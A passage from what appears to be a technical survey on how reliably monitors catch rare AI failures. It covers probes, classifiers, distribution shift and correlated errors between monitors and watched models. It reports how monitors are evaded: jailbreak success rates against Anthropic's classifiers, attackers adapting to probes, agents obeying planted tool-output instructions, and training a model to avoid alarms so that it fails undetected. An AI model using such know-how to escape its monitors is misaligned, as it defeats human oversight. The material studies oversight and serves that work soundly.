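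Physical robots provide a test with less familiar failures. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, monitored a robot arm that ran π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm failed in 11 of 19 attempts to place a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The monitor used only those sparse autoencoder features whose meaning the researchers could verify, such as "the hand is about to close". A simple linear rule combined the recent activity of these features into an alarm score. The researchers tested the rule on each attempt after fitting it to all the others.

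The main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups task, and both 95% intervals include 0.5, which is chance level. The researchers had also specified several variants in advance. The best variant for the stove task caught 8 of the 11 failures, and the best for the cups task caught 8 of 14. Each raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.3% to 53%. The researchers selected the best variant for each task after seeing the results, so these variants' figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

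The small number of failures may not have been the main problem. When the researchers refitted only the final alarm rule on equally small samples of simulated attempts by another robot model, OpenVLA, the median AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00. This fits the theory of transfer, in which the features are learned from plentiful data and only the rule on top of them has to be learned from few failures. On the physical robot, the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14% of the recorded frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in simulation. The cup monitor detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first. Those four attempts ended before the arm reached any state in which the monitor had learned to recognise a failure.

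A comparison of prompted monitors with trained ones gives less reason to rely on general knowledge. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 200 healthy AI training runs and 100 that eventually failed, for instance because the reward collapsed. At up to four points in each run, a monitor received everything logged so far and could raise an alarm. The prompted language models also received a description of the run and its code, but were not trained for the task. The trained monitors included *boosted trees*, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The researchers trained these on statistics of the curves from other projects. Each monitor's threshold allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs.

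| Monitor | Failures caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on curve statistics | 41% | 32–51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 36% | 27–46% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 29% | 21–38% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 22% | 14–30% |

The table leaves out a simple threshold on one logged quantity. The threshold caught 51%, but the researchers had used the same quantity to decide that 38 of the runs were failures. The intervals for the trees and the best language model overlap widely, so the trees' lead could be due to chance. Adding a language model's judgment to the curve statistics brought no clear improvement.

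These monitors had to predict failures before they happened, which is harder than recognising them. Even when the failure was only 2% of the training budget away, the best monitors had an AUROC of only about 0.74, and the logs may contain too little information for any method to do much better. About half of the boosted trees' alarms were false, even though a third of the runs in the sample failed. If only one run in a million failed, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one alarm in 500,000 would be true.

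The reasons the language models gave for their alarms suggest that general knowledge can also mislead a monitor. Among 90 alarms that Zhao and colleagues classified, the models cited the run's settings in 77% of the false ones and 50% of the correct early ones. In the correct alarms, they more often cited the shape of the curve or the size of the gradients, which are evidence about the particular run. It is reasonable to suspect a run whose settings often cause trouble, but many such runs finish normally.

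## Does a monitor keep working when the inputs or the watched model change?

A monitor's test results apply to the tasks and the watched model that its builders used in the tests. Users later bring new kinds of tasks, and developers update the model. Either change can make the monitor worse, and the general theory of such changes gives almost no guarantee against this when failures are rare.

### How much worse a monitor can get

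Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that covers any change in the cases or in their correct labels:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + λ.

D measures how much the old and new cases differ, relative to the class of rules the monitor comes from. Two rules in the class may disagree on one share of the old cases and a different share of the new ones. D is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of rules. λ is the lowest value of error on the old cases plus error on the new cases that any single rule in the class can achieve.

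The proof compares the monitor with that best single rule.

1. On new cases, the monitor is wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree on new cases at most D more often than on old ones.
3. On old cases, they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the monitor's old error, plus D, plus the best rule's errors on old and new cases, which together make λ.

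For the data-loss agent, suppose the monitor is wrong on 1 old task in 10 million, some rule is perfect on both old and new tasks, and D is 1%. The bound then permits about 100,000 errors in 10 million new tasks. Only 10 of the new tasks are failures, so the monitor could miss all of them and still satisfy the bound. Guaranteeing 90% recall would require D below 1 in 10 million. Harmless changes can easily make D larger than that. If the share of tasks involving spreadsheets rises from 5% to 6%, and two rules in the class disagree on exactly those tasks, D is already 1%.

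A far smaller change can make the monitor miss every failure. Suppose the trigger phrase never occurred in the old tasks but now occurs in one task per million and causes all the failures. D may then be only one in a million. It weighs all tasks equally, so its size doesn't show whether a change affects the few tasks where failures occur.

Builders can estimate D from unlabelled tasks by training a suitable classifier to tell old tasks from new ones, but the estimate is not precise enough for rare failures. With d = 100 and 10 million tasks of each kind, the theorem adds about 7 percentage points for sampling error. Reducing this to 1 in 10 million would take around 10¹⁹ tasks. Estimating λ requires labelled failures from the new source.

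The same reasoning gives a more useful limit when applied to failures alone. A fixed monitor's recall can change by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new failures, however rare failures are. But the builders need a sample of the new failures to estimate that distance.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes detect harmful requests rather than model failures, but a change in the inputs affects both kinds of monitor in the same way.

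The training data contained harmless and harmful examples of both short prompts and longer conversations. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on a separate validation set of short prompts. The test set also included very long prompts and harmful requests reworded to escape detection, neither of which appeared in the other sets. Its ordinary short prompts were all about coding, whereas none of the validation prompts were. No prompt appeared in more than one set.

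The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short ones with public code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

| Monitor | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over the prompt | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
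| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

The linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so a 90-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/10,000 of the weight. An *attention probe* learns to give some tokens more weight, but after training on short prompts it still missed most of the long harmful ones. The redesigned probe computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the request's score.

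Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more windows that could trigger one. If each of 90,000 separate windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, about 9% of harmless prompts of that length would do so. One of the other designs, which adds up the highest scores from 20 detectors, missed none of the long harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of the ordinary ones.

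Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The redesign avoids that expense because its designers knew that prompts would get longer and understood why averaging would fail. It might not help with an unforeseen change. The redesigned probe also missed 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations, although the training data included such conversations. The researchers chose this design for further study after seeing the test results, so its figures may be slightly optimistic.

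They also tested a *cascade*, which runs a more expensive monitor only when the cheap probe's score is inconclusive. The cascade accepts a prompt if the score is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm if it is above an upper one. Otherwise, a prompted language model classifies the prompt. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars overlap widely. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the language model accounts for nearly all of the cascade's cost.

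A two-stage cascade misses any failure its first stage clears, so it is still vulnerable to changes in the inputs. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### From synthetic training data to real conversations

Builders who have few real examples often train a monitor on synthetic ones, so the inputs change as soon as they deploy it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training conversations, while five of the six evaluation datasets contained human-written text.

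The probes still ranked conversations quite well after this change. The best probe design had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the four development collections. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the target collections to the synthetic data raised the probes' AUROC, and with more of them the probes overtook the best prompted monitor. The synthetic data still helped when combined with 256 target conversations. This agrees with a further result of Ben-David and colleagues, who showed that the best weighting of old and new examples depends on how many there are of each and how much the two sources differ. A few new examples should get a lot of weight if the old ones are misleading, and less if the sources are similar.

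The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it left out ambiguous conversations that a deployed monitor would have to judge. GPT-4o also labelled the evaluation data, and the researchers discarded conversations that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. They checked samples of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them.

### Anthropic's classifiers in use

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of a monitor that blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it calls a constitution.

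Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second generation, reports that the refusals and extra computation made the first system less practical to deploy.

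The second generation is a cascade. A probe screens every exchange, and the probe and a separate classifier together judge the ones it flags. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a summary of the work, reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cascade refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added about 1% to computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the cascade uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run the new classifier on every exchange.

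A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is excellent by the standards of published monitors, but it would still mean 5,000 false alarms in the agent's 10 million tasks.

Anthropic measured misses on deliberate attacks instead of ordinary traffic. In the 2025 test, 10,000 synthetic attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic also invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic had not changed the classifiers during that time, so recall against attackers can fall within days because they try new inputs.

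Testers made 198,000 attempts against the second generation over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic reports as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. This figure is not a miss rate, because most of the attempts were unsuccessful experiments by the same people, and one vulnerability can let through any number of later requests. The tests show that the system has become harder to attack, but they don't measure what share of harmful requests it catches in ordinary traffic, since those requests differ from the attempts of hired experts.

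### When a good score doesn't give a usable alarm

Builders have to choose a probe's threshold on one set of cases and rely on it for others. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested how well this works on four tasks, one of which used the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. Gao fixed each threshold in advance for a false-alarm budget of 5% or 10%. The table gives the results for monitors that combined activations with the visible text.

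| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% |
| A model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.80 | 3% | 58% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the test with planted instructions, a probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92 when it ranked single attempts by the agent. But at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. The combined monitor had 58% recall at the 10% budget, but its actual false-alarm rate was 20%.

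This overrun probably wasn't bad luck. A similar monitor, which read only activations, raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases when the budget allowed about 7. Gao calculates that this many would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases came from the same distribution. Both sets came from the same benchmark and agent but involved different user tasks, which was evidently enough to make the threshold wrong.

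There were too few normal cases to set a threshold for the browser agent. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among the normal cases. If 5% of normal cases score above some level, the probability that m independent normal cases all score below it is 0.95 to the power m, which first drops below 5% when m is 59. Gao had only 23. For the data-loss agent's target of 9 false alarms in 10 million tasks, the same calculation requires 3.3 million normal tasks.

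If reviewers handle whole tasks, the cases must also be whole tasks. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless attempts will flag 40% of harmless cases that contain ten independent attempts. Similarly, if the data-loss agent takes 100 steps per task and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, it flags almost 10% of tasks.

Gao had required at least 80% recall at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and activations clearly improved recall over text alone at the 5% budget on the first two tasks. The planted-instruction and browser tests show that a high AUROC is not enough evidence for deploying an alarm, but they were small and used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how often probes fail in general.

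### Updating the monitor after deployment

Another option is to keep training the monitor. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, did this for robot arms controlled by pretrained models. Their monitor is a small neural network that reads the robot model's activations. After each attempt, they refit only the monitor's last layer using the outcome (success or failure), with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

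The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of four robot models, in which the task and the model's weights changed without warning. A fixed monitor averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on its original task and 0.54 after the change. A monitor that was updated averaged 0.66 after the change. It was no better than the fixed one in the first 10 runs, but by runs 21 to 30 its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the fixed one. When nothing had changed, updating lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56.

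A separate rule adjusts the alarm threshold only after successful attempts, because only those can produce false alarms. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These steps balance when one success in ten sets off an alarm. After N successes, the rule guarantees that the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, no matter what changes.

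In simulation, this kept the false-alarm rate between 8% and 9% on average, but the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers the whole history rather than each new condition. Such combined changes also made the robot fail in up to 78% of attempts, which leaves only about 13 successes in a block of 60 attempts for correcting the threshold. Jadhav and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the physical robots because they had too few runs to set a 10% threshold.

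This method depends on frequent failures and prompt, correct labels. A robot that fails in a quarter of its attempts will fail several times in 20 runs, whereas the data-loss agent would take millions of tasks to fail as many times. The threshold rule needs no failures, but at a target of 9 in 10 million its guarantee would become useful only after about 23 million successful tasks. If a monitor stops suspicious tasks, its builders also can't see how those tasks would have ended, so they lack the labels they need most.

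### Why recall depends on the watched model

Even if the inputs stay the same and nobody touches the monitor, its recall can change because the watched model changes. A monitor detects some kinds of failure better than others, and its overall recall is an average:

recall = sum over all kinds of (share of failures of that kind × recall on that kind).

The watched model determines the shares. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of the data losses that involve a delete command but only 10% of those that involve overwriting a file. The table shows three versions of the agent, each handling 100 million tasks.

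| Version | Deletions | Overwrites | All failures | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 11 | 19 | 37% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |

Version 2 fails much less often than version 1, and the monitor misses fewer failures, but its recall has halved. Version 3 also fails less often than version 1, but the monitor misses more failures. Builders who assumed that recall was still 74% would expect the monitor to miss about 10 of version 3's failures, when it actually misses 28. As long as recall on each kind of failure stays the same, the number of missed failures can rise only if some kind becomes more frequent, as overwrites do here.

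Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed in a simulated car that a safety monitor's effectiveness can change when the driving software changes. Measuring the accident rate of a car with a monitor takes a great deal of driving. It takes less driving to measure how often the software creates a hazard and what share of hazards the monitor handles, and then calculate the accident rate from the two. The researchers argue that reusing an earlier measurement of that share after a software update is invalid, because the share depends on which hazards the software creates.

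Researchers took a neural network that was learning to drive and saved it at five stages of training. Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios without a monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same drives with a monitor that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor followed fixed rules and never changed.

In normal traffic, training from the second saved version to the fifth reduced the crash rate without the monitor from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%, so the crash rate with the monitor stayed at about 0.12 per kilometre. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version's crash rate was 26% lower than the second's without the monitor but 18% higher with it. Assuming that the monitor worked as well on the fifth version as on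 the second would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their simulated driver was far worse than any car on the road, and they studied only one training run. The share of failures the monitor caught also rose slightly between some versions, so the failures that remain after the driver improves aren't always harder to detect. But a safety argument can't assume that the monitor's recall will stay the same.

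A monitor's recall is likely to fall when developers use it to improve the watched model. Suppose they investigate every alarm from version 1 and prevent exactly the 74 failures that the monitor caught. The monitor has helped reduce the agent's failures to 26 in 100 million tasks, but it catches none of those 26. Training the model to avoid alarms could have a similar effect, and it could also teach the model to fail in ways that the monitor doesn't detect.

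Updating the watched model can lower a monitor's recall on a single kind of failure. Further training can change what the model's activations represent, which affects probes because they read those activations. A monitor that reads only transcripts avoids this problem, but the model may start to describe its actions differently.

After an update, builders can stage failures of each known kind, measure the monitor's recall on each, and recalculate average recall using each kind's new share of failures. In the example, a few dozen staged deletions and a few dozen staged overwrites would be enough to reveal the 90% and 10% recall. The shares are harder to obtain, because an improved agent produces few failures and the monitor's alarms overrepresent the kinds it detects well. Of the 12 version 3 failures that the monitor caught, 9 are deletions, although three quarters of all version 3 failures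 are overwrites. If builders know the recall on each kind, they can correct this distortion by dividing the number caught by the recall, which gives 9/0.9 = 10 deletions and 3/0.1 = 30 overwrites. The correction fails for any kind that the monitor never catches, and no monitor can detect every possible new kind.

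## What if the monitor and the watched model make the same mistakes?

The failures that a monitor overlooks may be the same ones that the watched model is prone to. Suppose the agent loses data when it wrongly judges that a user no longer needs a file, and the monitor checks each deletion by making that judgment again. In tests on files that users want to keep, each of them is wrong 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the agent deletes only one such file in 10,000 without setting off an alarm. The correct formula is

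probability that both fail = probability that the agent fails × probability that the monitor fails when the agent has failed.

The second factor equals the monitor's overall 1% only if the errors are *independent*, meaning that the monitor is no more or less likely to err when the agent does. If the same files confuse both, the second factor can be far larger.

### Why separately built systems fail together

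Engineers met this problem in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even versions written in complete isolation will not usually fail independently. Their model starts from the population of all programs that teams might write to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on x, so it measures how difficult x is. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

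probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so any differences in difficulty make joint failures more common than they would be under independence. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each show tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

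The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very difficult. Suppose half of all systems fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and 0.5% of systems fail on each of the others.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | One system fails | Two systems both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Other | 99% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| All | 100% | 0.995% | 0.252% |

The two systems fail together on about one input in 400. If their failures were independent, they would do so on only one in 10,000. When one fails, the other also fails about 25% of the time (0.252/0.995). A monitor from the same population as the agent would therefore miss about a quarter of the agent's failures, even though it is wrong on only 1% of inputs.

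Adding monitors helps, but slowly. About half of the agent's failures occur on hard inputs, and each new monitor misses half of those failures. Two monitors together miss about 13% of the agent's failures and three miss about 6%, even if one monitor's alarm is enough to count a failure as caught. If every system failed on the hard inputs, extra monitors would catch none of the failures there.

Failures can be rare and still be correlated. Suppose half of all systems fail each of two tasks in a million, and no system fails any of the others. The agent fails one task in a million on average, and so would the monitor if it did the same tasks, but the monitor misses half of the agent's failures because it would fail those tasks too.

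In one population of programs that Eckhardt and Lee constructed, the average program fails on one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but reaching that rate in this population takes seventeen. On any input where more than half of the population fails, adding voters makes the majority more likely to fail.

### Programs written by people and by AI

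Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then compared its output with a reference program's on a million more.

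Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and the reported statistics imply that this would have happened only about 126 times if the programs had failed independently.

One program from the University of Virginia failed only 323 of the million tests. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed 97, and the Virginia program also failed 94 of those. If the Virginia program had been used to monitor the Irvine program, it would have been wrong on almost all the tests the Irvine program failed, despite being 99.97% accurate overall. This was an extreme pair. Another Irvine program failed 260 tests, but no Virginia program failed any of the same ones. Comparing outputs could also have revealed some joint failures, because two programs can give different wrong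 answers on the same test.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero at one of them, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and did not show that N-version programming was useless.

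*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. With independent failures, the average after voting would have been below 1.

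### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with a third if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

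These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A monitor that answers each question itself and compares answers misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the agent. If the monitor is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and their answers match in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the agent's errors.

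On the larger leaderboard, models agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

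similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.5, and when one is wrong, the other is wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

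They also tested nine models as judges of 39 others. Each judge decided, without an answer key, whether written answers to 8,707 questions were correct, which is close to what a monitor does. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Model judges have the same bias when builders use them to measure reliability.

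*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is follow-up work that includes much stronger models. Judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared the judges' choices with trusted labels. The last column gives the number of independent judges equivalent to n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
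|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

If two judges have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability e + ρ(1 − e). For the three models from different companies, that is about 60%. As e shrinks, this probability approaches ρ rather than zero. So if the correlation stays the same, making the monitor and the agent more accurate can't bring the share of the agent's errors that the monitor misses below ρ.

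Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation, ρ, could not raise that figure above about 2.6 (1/ρ). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

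How hard the items were for people, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators, explained only 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that adjusting for difficulty to weaker models hardly changed the correlation between frontier models. These results do not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because θ measures difficulty for the systems in question, which may share difficulties that people and weaker models don't have.

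The size of this effect in a monitor is uncertain. The models in these studies made errors on at least several percent of questions, so the correlations may not hold for one-in-a-million failures. Mistakes in an answer key can also make accurate models' errors look more alike, because models that give the same right answer are all marked wrong. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, which could also lead better models to choose the same wrong answers.

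### Monitors with the same base model or training data

A monitor built from the agent's own base model starts with the same knowledge and gaps. If that model has learned that folders named "old" are safe to delete, the agent may delete one and the monitor may approve it. A copy can still catch slips that the agent would not repeat, such as a mistyped file name. It may also be best at interpreting the agent's reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues argued, so builders may have to weigh that advantage against shared errors of judgment.

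Switching to another company's model is a sensible precaution but doesn't solve the problem. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models.

An agent and its monitor can learn the same mistakes from shared training labels, even if their base models are unrelated. Suppose reviewers mislabel one kind of data loss as deliberate clean-up, and developers train both models on those labels. The agent then learns to cause this data loss, and the monitor learns to allow it.

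Several monitors of one kind have the same weakness as a single one, and a majority vote can discard correct answers that only a few of them give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was correct on 84% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5% and at least one model was correct on 98%. Raising an alarm whenever any monitor flags a problem would keep correct detections made by only a few monitors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

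### Reasons to expect fewer shared errors

In most of these experiments, the models all answered the same question. A monitor often has an easier one. For example, if it tests the agent's script on a copy of the files, it doesn't have to predict what the script will delete, so it need not repeat the agent's prediction errors. The best evidence for this comes from tasks with exact checks, such as the proofs about common divisors described earlier. Goel and colleagues accept that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but suggest that a judge may still favour answers in its own style. The argument that monitors can avoid the agent's mistakes because their question is easier is weakest when both systems have to decide what the user wanted.

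A monitor can also use information that the agent ignored. If the agent judges files by their names, a monitor that checks when the user last opened them may notice an active project in a folder called "old". In tests of monitors that approve payments, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that misleading evidence in one source led only the monitors reading that source to approve bad payments.

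The third possibility is to build the monitor by a different method. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the Eckhardt-Lee model to this case and shows that diverse methods can make joint failures less likely. If the two methods have difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂, the probability of joint failure is the product of the functions' averages plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂, which can be negative. If a different 1% of inputs is hard for each method in the earlier example, the second system fails about 0.75% of the time when the first fails, slightly less often than if their failures were independent.

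Knight and Leveson observed that hardware engineers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, rather than leaving such diversity to chance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend guarding AI components with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered. For example, a fixed rule that blocks deletions outside a project folder shares no training data with the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards themselves need AI to perceive their surroundings. Their report offers design arguments rather than measurements.

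Existing measurements are mixed. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Combining the two groups gave more independent evidence, but the combined panel was slightly less accurate than the three best judges alone (91.5% versus 93.3%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge at scoring work against written criteria, and found that their errors were correlated. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement among the human raters.

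### Measuring the overlap before deployment

Counting disagreements between the agent and the monitor cannot reveal their shared errors, because the monitor raises no alarm when it makes the same mistake. Builders need to run the agent on tasks with trusted answers and calculate what share of its failures the monitor misses. They can then compare this with the share of deliberately planted failures it misses. If the monitor catches 95% of planted deletions but only 70% of the agent's own deletions of the same kind, shared errors are a likely explanation.

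If the agent fails 100 times and the monitor misses 25 of those failures, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 18% to 34%. An agent that fails on 1% of test tasks produces 100 failures in 10,000 tasks, but the data-loss agent would need 100 million tasks to produce as many. Builders can collect failures faster by using harder tasks or a weaker version of the agent, though the overlap between the monitor's mistakes and the agent's may differ under those conditions.

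A correlation measured on such tasks can also mislead. In the worked example, if builders tested only the hard inputs, each system would fail on a random half of them. The correlation would be zero, but the monitor would still miss half of the agent's failures. Hossain and colleagues found a related problem in groups of judges, where errors concentrated in a small subgroup could lower the average correlation while making majority decisions less reliable. It is therefore safer to report the monitor's miss rate on the agent's failures, separately for each kind of failure.

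Builders also need to know why the errors coincide before they choose a replacement monitor. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how strongly each question leads models to a particular wrong answer, and then measures how much more two models agree than those estimates predict. If the agent and the monitor agree much more than predicted, a different base model may help. If they share many errors but agree little more than predicted, the task itself misleads most models, and a monitor that uses other evidence or another method is more promising.

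## How can anyone show that a monitor catches very rare failures?

Suppose builders test a monitor on eight of the data-loss agent's failures, and it flags all eight. Its measured recall is 100%, but a monitor with a true recall of 69% would pass the same test about one time in 20. So the test shows with 95% confidence only that recall exceeds about 69%.

### The rule of three

If an event has probability m in each of n independent trials, the probability that it never occurs is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

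(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

When m is small, the left-hand side is close to exp(−n·m), so n·m is about −ln(0.05), or 3. This gives the *rule of three*: if an event does not occur in n trials, its rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, if an agent completes three million checked tasks without data loss, we can be 95% confident that it loses data in at most about one task in a million.

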